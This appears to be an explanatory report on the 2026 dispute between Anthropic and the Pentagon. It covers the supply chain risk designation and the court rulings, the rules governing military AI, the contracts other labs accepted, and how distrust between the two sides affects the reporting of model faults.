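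The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition of a supply chain risk. But the courts disagreed about free speech, and the wording of the two statutes doesn't explain that. Lin found that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing them. Trump and Hegseth had attacked its rhetoric and ideology, and Michael had complained in his memo that it had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon. The majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting more AI regulation. The judges may partly have been considering different speech, since Lin focused mainly on Amodei's public criticism of the Pentagon's demand. She was also ruling on Trump's and Hegseth's posts, which contain the most hostile language.

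Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", according to Whitford (2026), in *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*. Henderson thought that "manipulate" took its meaning from the words around it in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", and so covered only subversive acts carried out by deception. In her view the law did not reach a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government disliked. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same label. (The Clearinghouse's summary has her position backwards, saying she thought that Anthropic did fit the definition.)

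On October 13, Anthropic asked for a rehearing by the panel or the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided on the request by November 20, and the exclusion remains in effect for now. That day, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch.

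### Which suspicions had evidence behind them?

Trump stereotyped Anthropic's staff when he called them "Leftwing nut jobs", and so did Hegseth in most of his statement, which referred to "Silicon Valley ideology" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Nothing in the Pentagon's file connects these labels to anything Claude did. They also fit poorly with a company that had dropped most of its restrictions when asked.

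Hegseth's charge of "duplicity" is more specific, but the evidence suggests that Anthropic was open about its position, even if one can call its conduct arrogant. The company had written its limits into its terms, defended them in months of emails and then refused his demand in public.

Michael's abandoned warning about a mid-operation shutdown was at least checkable, and it was wrong. Lin called it a "core misunderstanding" of the technology that Anthropic could easily have cleared up if the Pentagon had raised its concerns with the company before acting. Officials based a major security decision on a mistaken idea of how the system worked while they were still emailing the people who could have corrected it. This is the clearest practical damage from distrust in the case, although haste may have been just as much to blame.

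The worry about future versions is more plausible, but there was no evidence that Anthropic had secretly altered a model or planned to. The government also reported no wrongdoing to the court from a Pentagon audit of the company's existing technology.

Anthropic's leaders also made harsh judgments. On February 27, hours after the break, Amodei told employees in a memo that the safeguards in OpenAI's new Pentagon deal were "safety theater" and that much of what OpenAI and the Pentagon said about them was "just straight up lies". He thought officials disfavored Anthropic partly because it had not supported Trump. Lin later agreed that the government had punished the company for its public stance, but the accusation of lying went well beyond anything she decided. The press published the memo on March 4, so it can't have caused the designation the day before. The government still cited it in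 court to justify its distrust, using Amodei's anger about the punishment as a reason for it.

### The people on each side

Retired senior officers and former service secretaries (the civilian heads of the Army, Navy and Air Force) filed a brief supporting Anthropic on March 12, three days after the company sued. The former secretaries filed again in April. The Clearinghouse also lists supporting briefs from former senior national security officials and from Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary. Employees of OpenAI and Google also supported Anthropic in a personal capacity, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion.

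Anthropic's main opponents in the government were civilian officials rather than soldiers. Technologists were divided, since OpenAI and Google sold their models to the Pentagon while some of their own employees backed Anthropic in court.

The retired officers' support is still limited evidence of what the armed forces think. Like the people who signed protest letters, they chose to take part, and they no longer have to carry out missions with the software the Pentagon buys. Serving officers can't realistically file a brief against their own secretary, so the court papers can't show what the people who used Claude thought about losing it.

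## Who decides what a military AI system may be used for?

The limits on military AI come from laws passed by Congress, directives and ethical principles the Pentagon writes for its own people, and contracts with suppliers, which may or may not include the supplier's usage policy. The courts in the Anthropic case were interpreting procurement laws, and neither had to decide who ought to set those limits.

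### Five layers of rules

The law binds everyone involved, and officials generally can't waive it. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and forbids attacks likely to do excessive harm to civilians. The Constitution and surveillance statutes limit what agencies may collect about Americans. US law does not ban autonomous weapons as such.

Directive 3000.09 is the Pentagon's own policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and last revised in January 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The directive permits such weapons but requires realistic testing and, for many of them, approval by senior officials before development and again before fielding. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over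 the use of force. That phrase has never had a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people also disagree about what counts as an autonomous weapon.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for all of its AI, not only weapons. They say AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. "Governable" means that people can notice unintended behavior and switch the system off. The principles are broad, and there is no penalty for violating them. In 2021 the deputy defense secretary set out six "tenets" for applying them under the name Responsible AI, and a 2022 plan divided the work into 64 lines of effort. This history comes from *Artificial Intelligence*, a report by the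 Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

A contract binds the Pentagon and the supplier, and a lab's usage policy binds the Pentagon only if the contract includes it.

Suppose a commander wants a model to pick targets for a swarm of drones, with nobody approving the individual strikes. The law allows this if the attacks are lawful. Directive 3000.09 would require tests and probably a senior review, which could end in approval. The ethical principles call for a way to deactivate the swarm. An "any lawful use" contract adds no limit. Anthropic's usage policy was the only rule applying to Claude in January 2026 that prohibited this use outright.

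Suppose an intelligence analyst wants the model to profile every resident of an American city from location and browsing records. Directive 3000.09 doesn't restrict this, because it is about weapons. The law may not restrict it much either, since agencies have bought records from data brokers that they would need a warrant to demand from a phone company. Anthropic's usage policy was again the clearest prohibition.

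### The January 2026 strategy

Hegseth set out to remove that layer in his AI strategy, a six-page memo that the Department of War (2026) issued on January 9. The memo's main aim was speed. Annett and Giordano (2026) note in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, had argued that the Pentagon had historically deployed too little AI. Hegseth told his staff that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment".

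He ordered the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office to arrange for suppliers' latest models to reach military users within 30 days of public release. A supplier's ability to do this would be a "primary procurement criterion". The office also had to report every month on how fast its main projects deployed AI. One of those projects, Agent Network, develops AI agents for tasks "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. Military exercises that make no meaningful use of AI may have their funding reviewed.

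The 30-day rule could improve safety, because newer models are often more reliable and soldiers using a year-old model have to work with faults the lab may already have fixed. But the rule gives testers only a month to examine a model that may behave differently from the one it replaces.

Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with obstacles to data sharing, contracting and hiring. In a speech, he said that officials now treated such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The memo sensibly encourages offices to accept security approvals that other offices have already granted, which saves work without necessarily reducing safety. But treating a required test as a risk to the mission makes it harder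 for a tester to ask for more time.

Directive 3000.09 and the ethical principles aren't in a statute, so the Barrier Removal Board, which Michael's office runs, could in theory waive parts of them. There's no public evidence that it has done so.

In the memo's section on Responsible AI, which rejects "Utopian Idealism", Hegseth banned models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers and ordered benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models free of usage policies that might limit lawful military applications, and he gave officials 180 days, until July 8, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He also told the AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the memo, but none of these orders concerns whether a system works safely.

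The memo names no company, but Anthropic was probably one of those Hegseth had in mind. When he signed it, Michael and Amodei had been exchanging contract drafts for a month.

Some of the coverage exaggerated what Hegseth had done. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) lists responsible AI and ethical considerations among the blockers that he wanted to eliminate, but they aren't in his list. The article is right that the strategy leaves out the 2020 principles and doesn't rescind the policy on human control of weapons. It warns that commanders could interpret that policy differently or ignore it. (It calls the standard "meaningful human control", a phrase from international arms control debates that is stricter than the directive's own wording.)

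### The June 2026 memorandum

On June 5, President Trump extended much of this approach to the intelligence agencies and the rest of the national security system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) has four "pillars". Adoption means getting the most advanced models to national security staff without delay. Adaptation means buying commercial or open-source AI from many suppliers and customizing it, or building systems in-house, where security or the mission requires. Assurance requires systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and agencies to test them. Accountability forbids censorship, "ideological bias" and unlawful surveillance, and makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance.

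NSPM-11 also shows how easily a president can change this layer. One sentence in it rescinds President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 and the accompanying guidance, which prohibited uses such as removing humans from decisions to use nuclear weapons.

The rule that matters most to suppliers is in the assurance pillar. It requires agencies to ensure that "no commercial entity or adversary" can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule thus treats suppliers and enemies as sources of the same danger.

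The rule changes little on a classified network, where the supplier already can't reach its model. It matters more when the model runs on servers the supplier can still control. Officials could also read "prevent use of" broadly enough to cover a model trained to refuse certain lawful requests. The D.C. Circuit read a procurement statute much that way in September.

As far as the law permits, agency heads must end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the four pillars. The rule also covers subcontractors, so a lab can't avoid it by selling through a prime contractor. The government can end a contract for default, meaning the supplier broke it, or for convenience, which requires no fault. Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations, testing or sharing threat intelligence. They must report each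 waiver to two of the president's advisers, but the memo doesn't require them to tell Congress.

In principle, this rule also covers companies that help with unlawful surveillance, because accountability is one of the pillars. But the officials who enforce it would be those companies' customers.

Lawyers and civil liberties groups expected the memorandum to have large effects. The law firm Crowell & Moring told clients in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) that the four pillars would probably become contract requirements. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties.

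NSPM-11 gave the defense secretary 90 days, until September 3, to issue an updated Directive 3000.09. Crowell & Moring thought the update could radically change the American approach to AI in war, but the instructions are vague. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the four pillars, and the Pentagon must review it every year. No news of a revised directive seems to have appeared by early December, so the 2023 version is presumably still in force.

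Standard methods for testing national security AI were due by October 3. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had to submit them to White House officials for review but are required to publish them only "where appropriate", so the methods could be finished and still secret. The same is true of a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due in September.

### What other companies accepted

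OpenAI reached its agreement with the Pentagon on February 27, the day the government broke with Anthropic, and soon published parts of it. The Pentagon may use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but the models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. OpenAI also said the models would run only in the cloud, with the company's own safeguards, and that staff with security clearances would be involved.

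After the backlash, OpenAI announced a revision in early March. It added that the Pentagon would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans, including through personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. The revision covers the data-broker example fairly well, but the word "intentionally" leaves out one of Amodei's worries, that a model might gather more about Americans than its user meant it to.

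| Agreement | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | What the company can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until the break | Mass surveillance banned | Lethal autonomous warfare banned | Complain, sue or withhold the next model |
| OpenAI, as revised | No intentional domestic surveillance | Banned where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | Run its own safeguards in the cloud |
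| Google, April 2026 | "Not meant for" mass surveillance in the US | "Not meant for" use without proper human control | No veto over lawful operations |

OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes. OpenAI said that its contract refers to the rules as they stood at signing, so loosening the directive would not loosen the contract. If that is right, a new directive might allow a use that the contract still forbids, and OpenAI and the Pentagon would then have the same dispute that the Pentagon had with Anthropic. OpenAI's cloud safeguards might also conflict with NSPM-11, because software that blocks requests gives the supplier some ability to prevent a use.

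Google's contract is weaker. It says what the product is not meant for, which only describes a shared expectation, and it requires Google to help adjust its safety filters, so in practice the customer can change them.

The Pentagon's May 1 announcement about eight companies gave only their shared starting point, "lawful operational use". Any further limits would be in the individual contracts. In January, on the day the Pentagon released its AI strategy, Hegseth had announced that xAI's model Grok would be available on classified networks.

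The Pentagon accepted contract wording from OpenAI on the same two subjects over which it had broken with Anthropic, which suggests it was willing to accept some limits from a supplier. The main difference is who interprets the limits. Anthropic's policy explicitly banned two kinds of use, whereas OpenAI and Google mostly tied their limits to law, Pentagon policy or what the Pentagon considers proper human control. Officials who distrusted Anthropic may also have been more willing to accept similar wording from a company they liked better, but the contracts differ too much to prove this.

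### What the Senate committee proposed

Congress could settle part of the argument by writing limits into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included rules on AI and autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defense bill, which it finished on June 10. Democratic senators had introduced most of the text, and the committee's Republican majority accepted it. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee largely endorsed the Pentagon's embrace of autonomous weapons and urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

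The draft would turn the review process in Directive 3000.09 into law, so a defense secretary could no longer drop it alone. It also specifies what human judgment requires. People must be able to supervise a system, intervene, stop it and take manual control. The system must give its operators enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. AI could not decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, though the draft doesn't ban using it to choose nuclear targets.

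The commander with the drone swarm would therefore face firmer rules but could still get approval. The analyst profiling a city would be less constrained, because the committee's protections against domestic surveillance are less specific than those in other Democratic senators' bills.

A committee draft is not binding, because the House and Senate must still agree on a final text and the president must sign it. Provisions often change or are dropped along the way. Congress usually finishes the defense act in December.

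### Who should set the limits?

Elected officials have the best claim to decide how a country fights. They can lose their jobs over a bad decision, while a lab's managers answer mainly to investors. It would also be hard to run a war under many different company policies. If eight suppliers each had their own list of banned uses, an officer might find the same mission permitted on one network and forbidden on another.

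The usual reply is that accountability only works if somebody can see the decision. Much of the relevant activity is classified, and under NSPM-11, waivers go to the president's own advisers. "Any lawful use" also leaves open who decides what is lawful. In practice, the government's own lawyers decide first, and courts may never see a secret program. Defense One pointed out that lawmakers were already questioning whether the administration understood or followed the law when it attacked unarmed boats. This is a good argument for more oversight by Congress and the courts, but a weaker one for oversight by a company, which can't see what happens on a classified network either.

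Company limits also have an accountability problem, because a lab can drop them as quickly as it adopted them. Google removed its ban on weapons with a blog post, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during negotiations. People who relied on those promises had no say in these changes. The Pentagon can revise its directives and principles nearly as easily. Company limits and Pentagon policies therefore differ less in durability than people on both sides tend to assume, and both are easier to undo than a law.

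The labs know more than the military about how their models fail, which gives them a strong claim to speak about reliability. But failure depends on the task as well as the model. An error rate that is harmless in sorting maintenance reports could be disastrous in identifying targets. The military knows more about identifying targets than any lab does, so neither side can set a sensible technical limit alone.

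Broad contract terms make testing harder. The Pentagon's 2020 principle of reliability calls for AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses", with testing for each of them. A contract that allows any lawful use doesn't specify which uses to test. Such a contract can still be consistent with the principle if it only gives permission to use the model and the Pentagon then approves and tests each use separately. Safety would then depend on how well the Pentagon's internal approvals work.

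The argument that law lags behind technology applies mainly to surveillance. Legislators wrote much of surveillance law when a person had to read whatever the government collected, which limited how much the government could learn. AI models can read all of it, which removes that limit without violating any rule. The democratic remedy is a new law, but a lab can release several generations of models in the years Congress may take to write one. A company's own restrictions on use can serve as a stopgap. A skeptic would answer that stopgaps tend to become permanent, and that a company opposed to a lawful policy always has an incentive to call the law outdated.

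Who decides depends largely on how many suppliers there are. When several labs offer models of similar quality, one company's refusal doesn't set national policy, because officials can buy from another. If only one lab had a capable model, or if all of them agreed on the same limits, private managers would be making decisions that belong to elected officials. Anthropic's limits looked more like an ordinary refusal to sell once eight companies were on classified networks than they did when Claude was the main model there.

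### What is left of "responsible AI"?

Technologists and the military used to be able to agree on the phrase "responsible AI." The Pentagon's 2022 plan presented responsible AI as a way to overcome hesitancy and so get AI into use faster. The phrase was usefully ambiguous, because engineers could take it to mean restraint and commanders could take it to mean that the tools would work, without either having to persuade the other.

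In January 2026 Hegseth put "Responsible AI" in quotation marks and discussed it alongside diversity programs and "social ideology". According to GAO's summary of the new strategy, Responsible AI now means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The term had referred to limits the Pentagon placed on itself, but it now also covers removing limits set by suppliers. A company that offered "responsible" terms could now seem to be taking a political side.

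Distrust of the labs probably explains part of this change. The order against usage policies makes most sense as a response to suppliers who might say no. But the administration was attacking diversity programs throughout the government, including where no AI or technologists were involved, so domestic politics explains at least some of the wording. The administration hasn't abandoned the phrase, either. In June the White House promised in *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) that NSPM-11 would ensure the "responsible use" of AI.

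More of the substance of the 2020 principles has survived than the rhetoric suggests. In October, GAO still described them as the basis of the Pentagon's approach, and NSPM-11 contains close counterparts to several of them.

| 2020 principle | What it asks for | Nearest equivalent in NSPM-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | People use judgment and care, and remain answerable | Commanders and agency heads remain accountable |
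| Equitable | Deliberate steps to reduce unintended bias | A ban on embedding "ideological bias" |
| Traceable | Staff understand the system and can audit its data and methods | Training on AI's limitations, but nothing specific about audits |
| Reliable | Well-defined uses, with testing throughout the system's life | Reliability and robustness, with testing |
| Governable | The ability to notice unintended behavior and switch the system off | "Controllability", meaning monitoring and corrective action |

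The biggest change is to "equitable". Unintended bias includes a recognition system making more mistakes with some groups of people because its training data included few of them. "Ideological bias" concerns the politics of a chatbot's answers, so a model could pass a test for one kind of bias and fail badly on the other.

Problems with carrying out the principles began before the January strategy. The council that coordinates Responsible AI across the Pentagon stopped meeting in late 2024, under President Biden, and didn't resume until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Four parts of the Pentagon told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The lapse looks like ordinary neglect rather than hostility to engineers or their ideas.

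In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its AI office, which runs the Responsible AI program, from the deputy secretary to the research and engineering branch that Michael leads. That branch now oversees Responsible AI and also runs the board that removes barriers to deployment. Oliverio (2026) reports in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* that the AI office had filled only three of its ten authorized Responsible AI jobs by February 2026.

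GAO also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI project each. In four cases, respondents said that none of the project's requirements matched the Responsible AI tenets, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In three, they weren't sure whether anyone would continuously monitor the AI's output. According to Eisner's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), the ten projects included weapons for recognizing targets and seeing through camouflage. Ten selected projects can't represent the 378 uses of AI the Pentagon had counted by February, but they suggest that officials can't yet rely on internal approvals to supply the limits that an "any lawful use" contract leaves out.

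GAO recommended that the AI office define the council's role and how often it meets, and that it deal with the staff shortage. The Pentagon agreed to both recommendations.

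## How does distrust change what the two sides tell each other?

An official who approves a new use of AI needs to know how the model fails at that kind of work, and the lab usually knows more about this than anyone at the Pentagon. The lab needs to know what the work involves and how the model performed, and only the military can tell it. Much of this information is embarrassing, such as a bad test result or a mistake that nearly killed someone, and people share it more readily when they expect a fair hearing.

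### Who sees what

A lab knows how it trained a model, what it trained the model to refuse, how the model scored on internal tests and what weaknesses turned up later. The military knows its missions and the real material that users feed into the model. It also sees the mistakes that happen in service, including those that somebody catches in time.

Suppose a model mixes up two ships with similar names while summarizing intelligence reports. The analyst spots the error and corrects the summary. If nobody tells the lab, its engineers won't know to test for that mistake, and the next version of the model may well repeat it.

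Anthropic can't see the Pentagon's prompts or their risk scores. The August order of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California doesn't establish whether anyone at the Pentagon reads the scores. If nobody does, a growing record of risky prompts is going unused.

Anthropic's head of public-sector business said under oath that, outside the contract dispute, government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. That reflects well on the model, but it is also slightly worrying, because all language models make mistakes and agencies had used Claude for about two years. Some errors were probably never reported to the company. Anthropic did hear about the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), but the CDC was using the ordinary commercial model.

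Secrecy rules and business reasons would keep some of this information from being shared even if the two sides trusted each other completely. The last column of the table is partly guesswork, because neither side publishes a list of what it holds back.

| Information | Who has it | What hides it anyway | What distrust could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training methods | Lab | Trade secrecy | Little |
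| Known weaknesses and internal test results | Lab | Commercial caution | Fear that the buyer will use an admission against the lab |
| Prompts and answers on classified networks | Military | Secrecy rules | Little |
| Results of the Pentagon's own tests | Pentagon and cloud providers | Secrecy rules, in part | Vaguer feedback to the lab |
| Errors and near misses | Military units | Secrecy rules and lack of time | Fear that the lab will object to the use |

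### Secrecy or distrust?

Distrust matters most for information that people are allowed to share but don't have to. Anthropic had a Top Secret facility clearance, so the Pentagon could have briefed the company's cleared employees on some of Claude's failures. But a clearance alone doesn't entitle anyone to secret information. An official also has to decide that the person needs it for their work, and one who considers the company hostile will probably refuse more often.

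The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk without first giving the company a chance to respond to its reasons. Secrecy does not explain this, since the District Court found no evidence that sensitive information had prevented the Pentagon from hearing the company first, and the government later filed its entire record on the public docket.

The silence left at least one technical error uncorrected besides the mistaken fear of a remote shutdown. Under Secretary Emil Michael had warned of "drift", in which Claude could "degrade as new data is introduced" by Anthropic. A deployed Claude model doesn't change, so one email to an engineer could have cleared this up. The government's lawyers complained that Anthropic should have sent its technical explanation to the Pentagon instead of the court. Judge Rita Lin thought the complaint made little sense, because the company had not known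 the basis for the designation until it sued.

Even so, officials may have had a reason other than distrust for not asking. Lin concluded that they mainly wanted to make an example of Anthropic. If so, a technical correction would have been of little use to them.

By July the government was also citing a fear that Anthropic's products contained undisclosed guardrails, according to Lawfare. A full list of what Claude had been trained to refuse would have helped the Pentagon's testers and eased part of that fear, but it would also have given the government's lawyers evidence to use against the company. When the D.C. Circuit upheld Anthropic's exclusion, it noted that the company's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Hiding restrictions would still be riskier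 for a lab than disclosing them, but the ruling makes disclosure riskier than it was before.

A truthful warning is also easier to dismiss when it helps the person giving it. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, sent emails about Claude's failure modes that contained information a tester would want, but he was also using them to defend two contract limits that Michael opposed. The emails were probably both engineering advice and bargaining, and Michael could take them as either.

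Secrecy can produce distrust. Anne Neuberger became the first chief risk officer of the National Security Agency (NSA) shortly after Edward Snowden leaked thousands of its documents. In her article for CNAS, she recalls that people inside the agency and technology companies saw its work differently, and that this divide took time to heal. Neuberger, who was later a deputy national security adviser, also finds it unclear why the Pentagon wanted the freedom to analyze Americans' commercial data with AI, since the FBI would typically do that kind of search for unknown terrorists. If the reason is unclear to her, engineers at Anthropic can hardly be expected to assume it is a good one.

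### The executive's question

In January 2026, US forces captured the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Two sources told Axios that the forces used Claude during the operation (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). Claude was available to them through Palantir's software, and accounts conflict about what Anthropic said to Palantir afterward.

A senior official quoted in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) said an Anthropic executive contacted a Palantir executive to ask whether the military had used Claude in the raid. The official said the question was "raised in such a way to imply that they might disapprove", because people had been shot (IBTimes UK's *Report Claims US Military Used AI Model Claude in Venezuela Operation* has the fuller quotation). Another official told Fox News that the Palantir executive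 was alarmed and informed the Pentagon, and that many senior people there were starting to view Anthropic as a supply chain risk "given Anthropic's behavior".

Anthropic denied this. It told reporters that it had not talked to the Pentagon about Claude's use in specific operations, and Fortune (2026) reports that it also denied talking to industry partners about it. Before the designation, Amodei had assured the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to this use of its tools.

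Other reports make the exchange sound fairly ordinary. Semafor's *Palantir partnership is at heart of Anthropic, Pentagon rift* reports that it took place at a regular check-in between the two companies, where the Palantir executive "gathered" that Anthropic disapproved. According to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, the Wall Street Journal's sources said an Anthropic employee asked how the military had deployed the model, not whether it had. That sounds like an engineer following up on a product, whereas asking whether the model had been deployed would sound more like checking for a breach of the rules. Anthropic's denial is hard to reconcile with any of these versions, unless the company didn't count a question at a routine meeting as discussing an operation.

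Michael made the question the last item in his case against Anthropic, and wrote that the company's terms clearly permitted the use. He didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop it. The court papers don't name the operation, but the details match. The District Court noted that the Pentagon's file didn't show whether the executive was worried about Claude's ability to do the job, morality, the law, or something else.

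The Pentagon had a reason to care, because Palantir had built Claude into software that soldiers relied on. If Anthropic was going to object whenever someone was shot, both Palantir and the Pentagon needed to know before the next raid. Michael might also have doubted that Amodei's assurance reflected the views of everyone at Anthropic.

But Anthropic also had a good reason to ask, whatever the executive had in mind. It couldn't see how the military used Claude, and asking was one of the few ways to find out. It was also well placed to know whether the model was fit for that kind of work. By September the episode had grown, and the appeals court's opinion referred to a dispute over whether the contract barred Claude's use in an overseas operation, Stanciuc reports.

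The two sides also gave conflicting accounts of another exchange. An official told reporters that the Pentagon had asked Amodei about a hypothetical missile attack in which the military might need Claude's help. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the official said Amodei answered that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

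Nobody has published a record of either conversation, so outsiders can't tell who is right. Engineers and officers need to discuss hypothetical cases to find out where a system might fail, and they will talk less freely if newspapers may report an offhand answer as company policy.

### What other suppliers may have learned

The government's lawyers gave four reasons why the Pentagon had lost trust in Anthropic: the company's "questioning" of the Pentagon's position, its usage limits, the CDC's refused prompts and the executive's question. The District Court rejected this reasoning, but a rival's lawyers would still notice that two of the four were routine matters between a supplier and its customers. Anthropic had told the Pentagon during the contract talks that the CDC problem was "now almost resolved".

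Lin wrote that Anthropic was unique only in asking questions and publicly explaining why it refused the Pentagon's terms. The lesson for a rival would be to do neither. Extracts in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) show that the D.C. Circuit majority read the same events differently. The judges pointed out that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a large contract even though the company had campaigned for AI safety since its founding. The Pentagon also kept negotiating after Amodei's critical essay in January, and acted only when he refused its final terms.

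On the majority's reading, a supplier can criticize the Pentagon in public as long as it signs the contract. That may reassure a company that wants to publish essays, but it is less help to an employee wondering whether to ask a contractor about a raid, because the majority was ruling on public advocacy, not private questions. A cautious company might put its questions directly to the Pentagon in writing and explain the technical reason for each one. That would be fairly harmless and might even improve the answers.

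At the hearing in San Francisco, Lin asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. The government's lawyer was "reticent to offer" a yes or no.

In TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), technology trade associations warned the appeals court of a broader retreat from government work, saying companies would "rationally recalculate" whether it was worth the risk. They also complained that contractors had spent weeks studying social media posts and changing official statements to find out whether they had to rebuild their products.

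The biggest AI companies didn't leave. Nine days after the associations filed their brief, the Pentagon announced its classified-network agreements with eight companies. But a company that is afraid of its customer may well sign a contract and then say as little as possible. Some contractors may also lose touch with Anthropic altogether. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to assess whether to stop using the company's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

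Employees of rival labs worried that the government's measures against Anthropic would stifle professional debate. On March 9, hours after Anthropic sued, more than 30 people from OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting the company (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google Workers File Amicus Brief in Support of Anthropic*). They included Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean (Nolan, 2026, *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*). The District Court, which counted 38 signers, quoted their warning that the measures threatened to "chill open deliberation" among the people who best understand AI and its potential for "catastrophic misuse". Judge Lin cited the brief in support of her finding that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

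The brief is evidence of what these employees feared, but it doesn't measure how much anyone has stopped saying. The signers were willing to speak on behalf of a competitor. People who were too frightened to speak wouldn't have signed, so the brief can't show how many of them there are. Signing reportedly made some Pentagon officials more wary of Google. The best test would be to compare how many faults the labs reported to the Pentagon before and after February 2026, but those reports, if they exist, aren't public.

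### When silence is cheaper

An illustrative example shows how lower trust could stop a lab from reporting a fault. The costs are in made-up units.

Suppose a lab finds a weakness in a model that the Pentagon is already using. If the lab reports it and the Pentagon treats it as a fault to fix, the lab loses 1 unit in engineers' time. If the Pentagon drops the lab instead, the lab loses 100 units. If the lab says nothing, it has a 20% chance of losing 150 units later, perhaps because the model fails in use and investigators find out what the lab knew, so its average loss from staying silent is 30 units.

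If *p* is the lab's estimate of the chance of a fair hearing, the average cost of reporting is:

**p × 1 + (1 − p) × 100 = 100 − 99p**

Reporting is cheaper than silence when 100 − 99p is less than 30, so p has to be above 70/99, or about 71%.

| Chance of a fair hearing | Average cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10.9 | 30 | Report |
| 80% | 20.8 | 30 | Report |
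| 70% | 30.7 | 30 | Stay silent |
| 60% | 40.6 | 30 | Stay silent |

If the lab's estimate falls from 90% to 60%, its choice reverses, even though the weakness is as dangerous as before. Labs could also withhold reports from a Pentagon that would treat every one fairly, because they believed it wouldn't.

The lab in this example counts only its own losses. If the weakness could kill soldiers, staying silent may minimize those losses and still be by far the worst choice overall. Real labs aren't this callous, and many engineers would report a dangerous fault however much it hurt the company. The calculation probably matters more when a weakness is uncertain, such as an odd result that might be nothing, because people can tell themselves there is nothing to report yet.

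Whether the lab reports depends on more than trust. If tougher testing raised the chance of a loss from 20% to 30%, the average loss from staying silent would be 45, and the lab would report even at a 60% chance of a fair hearing. An incident-reporting scheme that protected suppliers who came forward could also help, by making them less likely to lose the contract for reporting.

Military units face a similar choice about whether to report problems. A unit that tells a lab about a targeting error also reveals that it uses the model for targeting. If the lab restricts that use, or its employees might protest, the unit may prefer to work around the error without reporting it, which would leave the same fault in the next model.

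### The Mythos exception

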